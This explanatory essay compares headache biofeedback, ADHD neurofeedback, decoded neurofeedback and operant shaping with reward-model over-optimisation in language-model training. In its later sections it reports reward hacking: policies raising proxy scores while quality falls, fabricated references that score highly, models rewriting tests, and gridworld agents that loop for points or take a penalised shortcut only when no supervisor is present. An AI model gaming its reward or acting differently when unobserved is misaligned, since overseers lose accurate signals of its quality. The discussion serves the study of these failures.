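EMG biofeedback for tension headache began with the theory that tense muscles around the skull cause the pain. A trainer places electrodes about an inch above each eye, and a display shows how tense the forehead is. The signal is a fall in that reading, and the target is a reduction in headache, which patients usually record in a daily diary.

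In 1980 Frank Andrasik and Kenneth Holroyd tested whether biofeedback relieves headaches by relaxing the muscles. They gave some headache sufferers feedback for lowering their forehead tension, some for raising it and some for holding it steady, and let all of them believe they were learning to lower it. Headaches improved in all three groups, though the theory predicted improvement only among people who lowered their tension. Holroyd and colleagues later reviewed such experiments and concluded that feedback for raising or holding muscle tension can help as much as feedback for lowering it, "under some conditions". The qualification is needed because another experiment with the same three kinds of feedback found relief only among people who learned to lower their tension.

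Holroyd, Penzien and colleagues (1984), in *Change mechanisms in EMG biofeedback training*, manipulated what people believed about their own success. They randomly assigned 43 students with recurrent tension headaches to four kinds of training. All the students thought they were learning to relax their foreheads, but half received feedback for tensing them. Within each half, a bogus video display convinced some students that they were greatly reducing the tension and others that they were reducing it modestly.

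Rains, Penzien and Holroyd (2008), in a short article with the same title, report that headache activity fell by 53% among students who saw large successes and by 26% among those who saw modest ones, regardless of how their muscle tension had changed. Relief correlated with changes in self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can manage something, but not with changes in muscle tension.

The comparison between the two displays is the strongest evidence here. Students were randomly assigned to the displays, so the display probably caused most of the 27-point gap. The correlation with self-efficacy is weaker evidence, because people may become more confident when their headaches are already fading. With about eleven students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for relaxing over tensing. Still, the students who trained to tense their foreheads and had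 fewer headaches are a clear example of the target improving without the signal.

A smaller trial seems to support the opposite conclusion. Holroyd, Andrasik and Noble (1980) assigned 31 people with tension headaches to EMG biofeedback, to a pseudotherapy that offered no chance to learn muscle control, or to recording their symptoms. The biofeedback group reduced both their muscle tension and headaches. The pseudotherapy group did neither, although participants rated the two treatments as equally credible. So a treatment's credibility alone is not enough to relieve headaches.

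The two results are compatible if feeling successful matters more than believing in the treatment. Someone can find a therapy credible without getting any evidence that they are good at it. Biofeedback gives that evidence from moment to moment, and the pseudotherapy probably gave much less. Holroyd, Andrasik and Noble suggested that changes in thinking and behaviour might explain the relief. In their trial, biofeedback improved both the signal and the target, but the trial cannot show that one improvement caused the other.

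Other trials also found little connection between changes in muscle tension and headache relief. Hart and Cichanski (1981), in *A comparison of frontal EMG biofeedback and neck EMG biofeedback*, trained one group with electrodes on the forehead and another with electrodes on the neck. Both groups reported fewer headaches, and people could change their muscle tension a great deal within the early sessions, but the changes in tension did not closely match the changes in headache. Rokicki, Holroyd and colleagues (1997), in *Change mechanisms associated with combined relaxation/EMG biofeedback training for chronic tension headache*, gave 30 young adults six sessions of relaxation and biofeedback. Just over half of them reduced their headache activity by at least 50%, while 14 untreated controls did not improve on any measure. Relief was again associated with gains in self-efficacy and not with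 changes in EMG.

Biofeedback can still relieve headaches. *Meta-analysis of biofeedback for tension-type headache* (2008) combined 53 studies and found an effect size d of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.84), which means that patients improved by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of the spread between patients. The benefit lasted through an average follow-up of 15 months and was larger than that of placebo treatments or relaxation therapies. A later trial of 64 patients, *Efficacy of biofeedback in the treatment of migraine and tension type headaches* (2009), found that biofeedback added nothing to relaxation training, but it included patients with migraine, which seems to respond less to biofeedback than tension headache does.

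The meta-analysis cannot show why the treatment works. Muscle tension fell and self-efficacy rose across the same studies, so either change could explain the average effect. Finding out which one does requires an experiment that separates them, as the 1984 experiment did with its false displays.

### How a treatment can work without working through its signal

Holroyd and colleagues describe two explanations of how biofeedback eases headaches. In the older one, patients learn from the feedback to control their muscles and use that control at the right moments, so muscle tension falls and the headaches ease. In the newer one, patients see that they are succeeding and become more confident. They then cope differently with stress, their stress responses weaken and the headaches ease. Both explanations begin with the same feedback display and end with the headaches recorded in the same diary,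 but only the older one includes a fall in forehead tension.

The newer chain depends on a signal that the patient can appear to move, and what the signal measures matters little. This chain would also explain why a successful patient might mistake the cause of their recovery, since the falling EMG reading is what gives them confidence. Holroyd and colleagues think both chains probably operate, in different proportions in different people.

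A third possibility is that feedback works through general relaxation, which is how researchers suggest neck feedback helps migraine. Their study, *Altered muscle activity during rest and during mental or physical activity*, found almost no difference in neck muscle tension between people with migraine and healthy people, either at rest or during tasks. If the patients' muscles were not unusually tense, relaxing them is unlikely to explain the benefit.

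A policy-gradient update has no counterpart to the causal chain through confidence, because a model's parameters can change without the model feeling encouraged. Developers can therefore learn more from the headache trials about evidence than about mechanism. If a score and a trusted measure of quality both rise during training, some other part of the training may have improved the quality.

### ADHD and the importance of blind raters

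Neurofeedback for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has been less successful. Trainers usually reward children for weakening the slow theta rhythm (4 to 7 Hz), strengthening the faster beta rhythm (13 to 30 Hz), or controlling the slow voltage shifts that accompany preparation for a task. The target is fewer symptoms of inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity in everyday life.

Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, gathered 38 randomised trials with 2,472 participants. For each trial they calculated a standardised mean difference:

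SMD = (average improvement with neurofeedback − average improvement in the control group) / standard deviation before treatment

Their main analysis used only ratings by people who probably or certainly did not know which treatment the participant had received. Twenty trials had such ratings, and the SMD was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18. On a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a difference of 0.4 points. The interval is compatible with a small benefit, but a moderate one is unlikely.

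The choice of rater matters because ADHD has no blood test, so someone has to judge the child's behaviour. A parent who has brought a child to many sessions has more reason to hope for a change than a teacher who has not heard about the treatment, so the parent may notice every calm evening. In a 2013 analysis by the same research network, ratings from the people closest to the treatment gave an effect of 0.59, while ratings from people who were probably blinded gave 0.29. In the newer analysis, ratings from the closest group still gave effects of 0.19 to 0.26.

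Wishful thinking could explain that gap, but children may also behave differently at home and at school, so a parent could see a real improvement that a teacher has no chance to see. Westwood and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because most trials provided the training in one setting and collected the blinded ratings in another. Trials with a sham control, in which even the parents do not know who received real feedback, can avoid this problem.

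Results were slightly better for the oldest and best-studied training protocols. Nine trials of them gave an SMD of 0.21 (0.02 to 0.40) on blinded ratings. Westwood and colleagues doubt that patients would notice so small a benefit, and it disappeared when they analysed inattention and hyperactivity separately. Processing speed also improved, by 0.35, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.69, and six of the fifteen estimates came from three trials whose control groups overlapped. Attention, inhibition and working memory did not improve on tests.

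Only about half of the trials with blinded ratings checked whether the children's brain activity had changed. Without that check, we cannot tell whether the children failed to change it or changed it without benefit. Westwood and colleagues separately analysed the trials that reported a significant change in the expected direction, and symptoms improved no more in those trials than in the rest. This is the signal-only outcome, but it rests on only five trials, and muscle tension could have been mistaken for learning.

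Researchers in these trials generally rated symptoms before training, soon after the last session and sometimes again months later. If a child's attention improved in the early sessions and then slipped back while the signal kept rising, these ratings would look the same as if attention had never improved.

### A case where both improved

Training can work as intended when the signal is closely tied to the target. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* (He, Everest-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) describes training people to avoid short bursts of strong beta activity over the part of the brain that controls movement. Earlier studies had found slower reactions after such bursts, and people with Parkinson's disease, who have trouble starting movements, have too many of them.

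Twenty healthy people aged 18 to 21 received either real feedback or sham feedback, with ten in each group. In each trial, a basketball drifted across a screen for four seconds. The computer checked the beta rhythm every quarter of a second, and the ball dropped whenever average beta power over the previous half-second exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that a resting person would exceed it a quarter of the time. Two to three seconds after the ball disappeared, participants saw a cue to pinch a force sensor as fast as possible. They tried to keep the ball up in half the trials and only watched it in the rest.

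People with real feedback reacted in 0.349 seconds on average after watching the ball and 0.319 seconds after trying to control it. People with sham feedback, whose ball moved according to recordings from other people, averaged 0.336 and 0.328 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew who had which kind of feedback. Both groups reported similar effort and strategies, most often imagining a movement.

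The sham group's recordings suggest that these strategies reduced beta bursts a little even without useful feedback. Real feedback reduced them further. Hemispheres with larger reductions in burst time tended to show larger gains in speed, and within each person, pinches were faster on trials with less burst activity before the cue. Average beta power also fell during training, but it did not predict reaction time. Rewarding lower average power might therefore have produced a similar display with less effect on speed.

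Muscle activity is an unlikely explanation. Sensors on the forearms and hands detected no extra movement during the training trials. Some people may have relaxed their faces, since power also fell in a band around 27 Hz, where facial tension shows up, and nobody recorded the facial muscles. But bursts in that higher band were unrelated to reaction times.

The statistics are weaker than the design. He and colleagues counted each person's two hemispheres as independent, which turned 20 people into 40 data points. They justified this by showing that people's success with one hemisphere did not correlate significantly with their success with the other. With ten people, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a substantial one. The result is a promising case of signal and target improving together in a task that lasts a third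 of a second.

### Rewarding a classifier's opinion of a brain scan

Decoded neurofeedback is the closest human counterpart of training with a reward model, because the reward comes from a classifier that is trained on labelled examples and then used to score unlabelled brain activity.

Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues introduced decoded neurofeedback in *Science* in 2011. Participants first looked at striped patterns in three orientations while lying in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used the scans to train a decoder that estimated, from activity in the early visual areas, which orientation a person was seeing. On later days, they showed no patterns and asked participants to "somehow" regulate activity at the back of the brain to make a green disk on the screen grow. The disk's size depended on the probability that the decoder gave to one of the orientations, and a larger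 disk earned participants more money.

The disk grew over the days of training. Participants described various strategies, but none related to the orientation in question. When the researchers told them that the disk had depended on one of the three orientations and asked them to guess which, they did no better than chance. Yet they had become better at recognising that orientation in a visual test, and not the other two.

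Did their brains reach the state that the decoder was supposed to detect? The disk alone cannot settle it, for a reason that a little algebra makes plain. A common kind of decoder gives each orientation k a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity x in many small volumes of brain (voxels), and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(w_k · x) / (exp(w₁ · x) + exp(w₂ · x) + exp(w₃ · x))

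Only the differences between the scores affect the result, so with three orientations the decoder's output depends on two numbers. If the region has 200 voxels, activity can change in 198 independent directions without altering any of the probabilities. Every pattern that produces the same two numbers earns the same reward, whether or not it resembles the activity that occurs when a person looks at stripes. These patterns form a response class in Skinner's sense.

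The visual test is better evidence because it did not depend on the decoder. A specific improvement for the trained orientation would be hard to explain if the rewarded activity had nothing to do with seeing that orientation. The improvement shows that the two brain states had enough in common to affect later perception, but not that they were the same.

A 2018 study of fear by Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues shows why the choice of independent test matters. The researchers used decoders built partly from other people's brain scans to train people who feared certain animals, such as snakes or spiders. After training, pictures of the targeted animal caused less sweating and a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat. Participants' ratings of their own fear did not clearly change. By the physiological measures, both the signal and the target had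 improved, but a patient who wants to be less afraid would probably say that only the signal had.

A decoder has one advantage over a reward model, which is that its training labels record a fact (which picture was on the screen) rather than somebody's preference between answers. But both give confident scores to inputs far from their training examples, and training by reward tends to produce such inputs.

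### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers can watch this happen much more closely in language models than in people. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Paying people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores were the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against a proxy while tracking the gold reward.

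They needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved a policy from its starting point. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the optimised policy, π₀ is the original policy, and the average is over answers sampled from π. A KL of 2 means a typical answer is about e² ≈ 7 times as probable under π as under π₀. Gao and colleagues used the square root, d = √KL, as their distance.

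They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the original policy writes n answers and the computer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores update the policy's parameters. The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well, counted from its starting level:

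best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. The RL formula cannot hold at the very start, where its slope becomes infinite. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward has risen by α²/(4β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For RL, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance.

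With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Sampling only 16 gives a gain of 0.99, or 79% of the maximum. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The number of samples required therefore keeps best-of-n users from the worst part of the curve. RL has no such limit, because each update starts from where the previous one left off.

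Larger proxy models and more comparison data raised the peak. A larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise more.

Ordinary measurement error cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose each answer's proxy score equals its gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, with variances G and E. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold reward then rises by G/(G + E) for each extra point of score. If the variances are equal, it rises half as much as the score. Choosing answers with higher scores therefore improves them less than the scores suggest, but never makes them worse on average. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to become larger or more one-sided among the high-scoring answers.

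Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why a reward model's score might rise without the answers improving. Early in training, the policy writes answers like those the reward model learned from, and a high score usually indicates quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in that data. The scores of these answers depend mostly on features that used to accompany quality, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. The invented references in the earlier three-answer example are another such feature.

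Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true reward and the proxy the proxy gap, Δ = r* − r̃. The gap becomes a problem when it varies from one answer to another, because a policy can then raise its score by moving to answers that the proxy overrates. A proxy that added 10 points to every answer would have a large gap everywhere but would still rank the answers perfectly.

Their larger idea, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, is that exploitation results from reducing many human values to one number. A sound proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will favour it. The decoder has the same problem, because different patterns of voxel activity can receive the same score. So do verifiers, since a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented working.

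Wang and colleagues also expect exploitation to get worse as models become more capable. They describe a progression from padding and flattery, to fabricating reasoning and appealing to a judge's biases, and then to rewriting the tests that determine the reward. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not over-optimise more, but they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters that could only write text. Their result is therefore little evidence about models that can edit test files.

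Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested the effect of collecting new judgements during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). After each round of optimisation, they gathered comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but so did the gains in quality. Policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover if the next round continued from them, and restarting from the original model was safer. The 2023 curve therefore describes what happens when the proxy stays fixed. In neurofeedback, the decoder or the formula that turns an EEG into a tone usually does stay fixed.

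### What serves as the gold measure

All these results depend on some measure that the researchers trust more than the signal. Clinicians and AI developers choose very different ones.

| Training | Signal | Gold measure | Outcome | Weakness of the gold measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache students with feedback for tensing | Lower forehead tension | Headache record | Target only | Belief can affect how people report pain |
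| ADHD trials with evidence of learning | Change in brain activity | Ratings by probably blinded observers | Signal only | Observers may not be present where behaviour changes |
| Beta-burst training | Fewer bursts | Reaction time | Both | One brief laboratory task |
| Decoded neurofeedback for stripes | Decoder's probability | Visual test | Both | Tests a later effect, not the brain state itself |
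| Policy optimised past the peak | Proxy reward model's score | Larger reward model's score | Signal only, with the target getting worse | The larger model is itself a proxy |

For headache, the gold measure is very close to the target. Pain is what the patient feels, so if a false display reduces it, the relief is real even though the theory behind the treatment is wrong. A gold reward model is much further from what developers want. It cannot check whether a cited reference exists without a way to look it up, and it may share blind spots with a proxy trained on its labels. A policy could therefore get worse by human standards while its gold reward stays high.

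Because the gold reward is easy to measure repeatedly, Gao and colleagues could measure it at many points during optimization and find its peak. Clinical trials usually measure symptoms only a few times. Headache diaries are an exception, because patients fill them in every day. A clinic could compare the diaries with the EMG readings each week to see whether the two diverge during training.

Blinding also protects biofeedback studies better than it protects comparisons of AI answers. A teacher who does not know about a child's treatment can judge the child without expectations, and the child has not been trained to impress that teacher. People who compare AI answers often do not know which model wrote them either. But if a policy has learned to flatter or sound authoritative because the raters whose judgements trained the reward model favoured such answers, a blinded rater who shares their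 weaknesses may favour them too.

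## Shaping by successive approximations

A trainer cannot reward behaviour that never occurs. A pigeon new to the chamber may not peck the disk for hours, and a child who avoids people's eyes may never hold eye contact for five seconds. Shaping solves this by rewarding successively closer approximations of the target behaviour. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word "shaping" to Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", though descriptions of the procedure are older.

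To teach a pigeon to peck a disk, Skinner first gave it grain when it happened to turn slightly towards the disk. Once the bird turned that way often, he waited for a step in the right direction, then for the head to come forward, and finally for the beak to touch the disk. At each stage he stopped rewarding the previous approximation. The method depends on variation, because some turns of the head go a little further than the rest, and those become the new standard. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* recounts an early application from 1943, when Skinner set out to train pigeons to guide missiles.

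A shaped peck depends partly on what the pigeon already tends to do. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, who lit a disk and then delivered grain whether or not the bird had pecked. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 pigeons had pecked the disk, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons evidently tend to peck at things that signal food, so a trainer who shapes a peck starts with behavior close to the goal.

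The hard part of shaping is deciding when to ask for more. Suppose the length of a child's eye contact is normally distributed across attempts. If the trainer demands one standard deviation more than the average, about one attempt in six earns a reward. At two standard deviations, about one in 44 does, and at three, about one in 740. The child may stop trying long before the 740th attempt, and the trainer then loses the short glances that earlier rewards had built up.

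If the criterion rises too slowly, each extra reward strengthens the early form of the behavior, and better variants become rarer as the learner repeats that form more exactly. Skinner wrote of a similar effect in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, where a pigeon's steady rate of pecking, after long exposure to one schedule, "resists any change to other values".

Skinner also described an experiment in which a fixed criterion made behavior unstable. A pigeon earned grain for a peck only if it had paused for at least three minutes, and any earlier peck restarted the wait. If a bird earned slightly too little, it grew hungrier, pecked sooner and earned even less. One that earned slightly too much found it easier to wait, so it earned more until it was full and the experiment ended. Skinner solved this by changing the required pause whenever the bird's performance drifted, and he kept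 one pigeon responding around the clock for 1,500 hours.

### Percentile schedules

Skinner adjusted the criterion by judgement. Platt (1973) developed schedules that adjust it by rule, so that an experimenter can control how selective the criterion is and how often the learner meets it. In 1994 Gregory Galbicka outlined how trainers could use such percentile schedules to make the art of shaping more objective. The trainer chooses a number of recent responses to compare against, m, and the share of responses to reward, w. Training then repeats four steps:

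1. Sort the last m responses from lowest to highest.
2. Take the response at rank k as the criterion, where k = (m + 1)(1 − w).
3. Reward the next response if it exceeds the criterion.
4. Add that response to the list and drop the oldest.

With m = 9 and w = 0.3, k is 10 × 0.7 = 7. If a child's last nine periods of eye contact, sorted by length, lasted 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.5 seconds, the criterion is the seventh value, 2.4 seconds. A new period of 2.6 seconds earns a reward. If it replaces the 1.1, the criterion rises to 2.6 seconds. After a run of short glances, the criterion falls again.

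The formula works because a child who is neither improving nor getting worse is equally likely to produce a new response at any of the ten ranks among itself and the previous nine. To beat the seventh-ranked old response, the new one must rank eighth, ninth or tenth, and the probability of that is 3/10. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. A child who is improving will earn rewards more often than that, and one whose responses often tie will earn them less often.

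Some teachers use a simpler rule and reward only a new personal best. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* warns that this makes rewards very scarce. By the same symmetry, if a learner is not improving, the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the first 50 attempts earn about 4.5 rewards on average. The percentile schedule above would give about 15.

Hall, Maynes and Reiss used a percentile schedule with six boys who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited form of intellectual disability that often makes people avoid eye contact. A therapist held a snack close to his own eye and asked the boy to look, and the schedule set how long the boy had to look to earn the snack. Over two days, eye contact lengthened steadily in five of the six boys. But a boy could also have met the criterion by looking at the snack.

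A later study by the same research group, *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome* (Gannon, Britton and colleagues, 2018), makes that explanation less likely, at least for its own version of the training. The researchers replaced the immediate snack with praise and tokens and added relaxation training. They randomly assigned 20 boys to 160 or 320 training trials. Before and after training, each boy talked for five minutes with a woman he did not know while an eye tracker recorded where he looked. Boys assigned to the longer training improved more in these conversations, in which nobody held up a snack. The study had no untrained group, so it does not show how training compares with no training.

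### Group-relative scoring

A common method for training language models also compares each attempt with the learner's own other attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the computer converts each answer's reward Rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The advantage replaces R − b in the policy-gradient update. Suppose five answers score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is about 2.1, so the advantages are −0.95, −0.48, −0.48, 0 and +1.91. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first three less likely.

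GRPO differs from a percentile schedule in some details. It compares answers written at the same time instead of successive responses, makes larger updates for larger differences in score, and discourages below-average answers. If a trainer raises the standard too fast, a pigeon that earns nothing eventually stops responding. In GRPO, if every answer in a group scores zero, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy, so the developer mostly wastes computation.

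More importantly, percentile schedules and GRPO both evaluate each response against the learner's other responses. If every score rises by 10 points, neither the ranks nor the advantages change. Improvement therefore never permanently satisfies the criterion, and the pressure to raise the signal continues throughout training. GRPO can even magnify small differences. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.06 produce nearly the same advantages as the scores above. When a policy's answers have become nearly equal in quality, a quirk of the reward model that shifts scores by a few hundredths of a point can determine which answers training strengthens.

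Neither rule depends on how the learner raised the signal. In the earlier toy example, the trainee's signal is brain activity plus five times muscle tension, where brain activity has a standard deviation of 1 and muscle tension has a standard deviation of 2. If a percentile schedule rewards the top 30% of readings, muscle tension in the rewarded moments averages 1.15 standard deviations above its usual level, while brain activity averages only 0.12 above its own. The Warsaw trainers' hand-adjusted thresholds had the same weakness, since a student could meet each higher threshold by tensing more.

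Skinner found a milder case when he rewarded pigeons for pecking faster and faster. They reached 10 or 15 responses per second, but their head and beak movements became very small. He doubted whether these responses could properly be compared with responses at a lower rate.

### Reward shaping in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the similar term "reward shaping" for a different procedure. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding supplementary rewards that make a task easier to learn, and credits animal training as the inspiration. Skinner, however, kept one kind of reward and changed what the animal had to do to earn it. He stopped rewarding an approximation once the animal had moved beyond it, whereas the added rewards in reward shaping usually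 stay in place.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal, and rewarded it for moving towards the goal. They did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning more reward during the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The developer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher number for positions nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward R plus the change in potential:

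R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A move towards the goal now adds reward, and a move away subtracts it.

A small example shows why potential-based shaping removes the advantage of going in circles. An agent starts three steps from a goal worth 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can ride straight to the goal, or ride one step closer and one step back forever. One developer adds 4 points for every step towards the goal and ignores steps away. Another uses a potential of −4 times the distance to the goal, which is −12 at the start and 0 at the goal.

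| Added reward | Total for riding straight to the goal | Total for riding back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0 |
| 4 points for each step closer | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| Change in potential | 20.1 | 12.0 |

The bonus makes riding back and forth the better choice. Rewarding the change in potential instead adds 12 points to both totals, so the straight route keeps its lead of 8.1. When we sum the discounted changes along any route, the potential of each intermediate position is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the goal has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route.

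The addition therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several standard algorithms, the addition leads to exactly the same updates as starting the agent with estimates of future reward that already include the potential. The potential guides where the agent explores, and the agent can correct misleading estimates through experience.

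As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the theorem, potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, so if the best policy under the original reward is an exploit, it remains the best one after shaping. In the earlier example, a careful answer scored 2, a plainly wrong one 0 and one with invented references 4. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and developers normally set γ to 1. If finished answers have a potential of zero, the added rewards for every answer sum to the same constant, c = −Φ(prompt). The scores become 2 + c, c and 4 + c, so the answer with invented references still scores highest. In a method like GRPO, which compares only the totals for whole answers, subtracting the average removes c, so the added rewards have no effect.

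Developers also add many rewards that the theorem does not cover. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler additions that lack the guarantee. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that developers training language models add rewards for length, format, style and progress through the steps of a problem. It warns that each addition gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, a reward for careful-looking reasoning may teach a model to insert logical connectives without doing the reasoning.

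One method in the survey, ThinkPrune, is close to shaping in Skinner's sense. It gives zero reward to any answer longer than a set limit and lowers that limit with each round of training, so the model gradually learns to reason more briefly.

### Flattening the top of the reward

"Reward shaping" can also mean transforming the reward model's score before it reaches the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their own version, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r_ref of an answer that the original model gave to the same prompt:

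reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

The reward again follows the Bradley–Terry formula and is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the old one. Raising the new answer's lead in score from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The formula therefore narrows the gap in reward between an answer that exploits the reward model and an honest one with a lower score, but the exploiting answer still earns more.

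Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other remedies on a model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Another AI model then compared the trained model's answers with answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data using the raw score, the judge preferred the trained model in 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. When asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, one model trained this way praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

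Clipping the score to a band around its average did not help, and four of the other remedies also failed to stop the decline. Averaging the parameters of five reward models gave a win rate of 61%, rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum gave 67%, and PAR gave 71%. During a second pass, the first two win rates fell while PAR's held steady.

These win rates depend on an AI judge, which may have its own weaknesses. In a separate experiment, two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the PAR-trained policy 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%, but each agreed with the AI judge on only about three quarters of the pairs.

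PAR did little to raise the peak quality reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality near that peak for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training.

The benefit of PAR also depended on the algorithm, and was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and to about 62% with PAR. A Qwen model did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues think PAR helps largely by keeping the critic stable, and these results fit that explanation.

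Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which stretches out the differences that PAR compressed. If three answers lead the old one by 3, 4 and 5 points, their advantages without PAR are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. PAR squeezes the three rewards into the range from 0.95 to 0.99, but GRPO's division turns them into advantages of −1.36, +0.35 and +1.01, so the best-scoring answer gets almost as strong a push as it would without PAR.

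Unlike a percentile schedule, PAR compares the policy with a fixed standard, its old answers. The further the policy's score rises above theirs, the less it gains from raising the score again. Psychologists can limit a percentile schedule in a similar way by rewarding closeness to a chosen value. For example, experimenters have rewarded rats for runs of lever presses that were closer to 12 than two thirds of their recent runs were. A rat that usually makes runs of three earns food for a run of nine, but not for a run of 30.

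### Settling on the first thing that pays

In all of these methods, the learner must produce a behaviour before reward can strengthen it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether capable models vary their behaviour enough for this to work. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. Some of the puzzles have an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The models saw the grid, their own symbol and the available moves, but were not told the goal.

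Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained using GRPO, with four attempts per group. Before training, the models performed near the bottom on both measures, and training then caused the two measures to diverge.

In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction around a track, and the designer wants completed laps. Models of every size learned to step onto one arrow, step back and repeat. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The models never tried a full lap during training. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward treats the shortcut as a violation either way. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden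 reward of about 25.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. An untrained agent of the older kind moves at random and sometimes finds a better route. A language model can read the grid, so it heads for the nearest reward and succeeds at once. GRPO reinforces this behavior because it scores higher than the more erratic attempts in the group, and other routes become even rarer. This closely resembles what happens when a trainer keeps rewarding an early approximation for too long. With four attempts per group, a route that the policy takes once in a thousand attempts appears in only about one group in 250.

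None of the tested remedies changed the outcome. Assigning credit to individual steps led to the same habits, as did letting the model see ten past moves instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration made the model try more routes in Absent Supervisor, but the model settled on the shortcut after finding it. A small bonus for randomness in word choice had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

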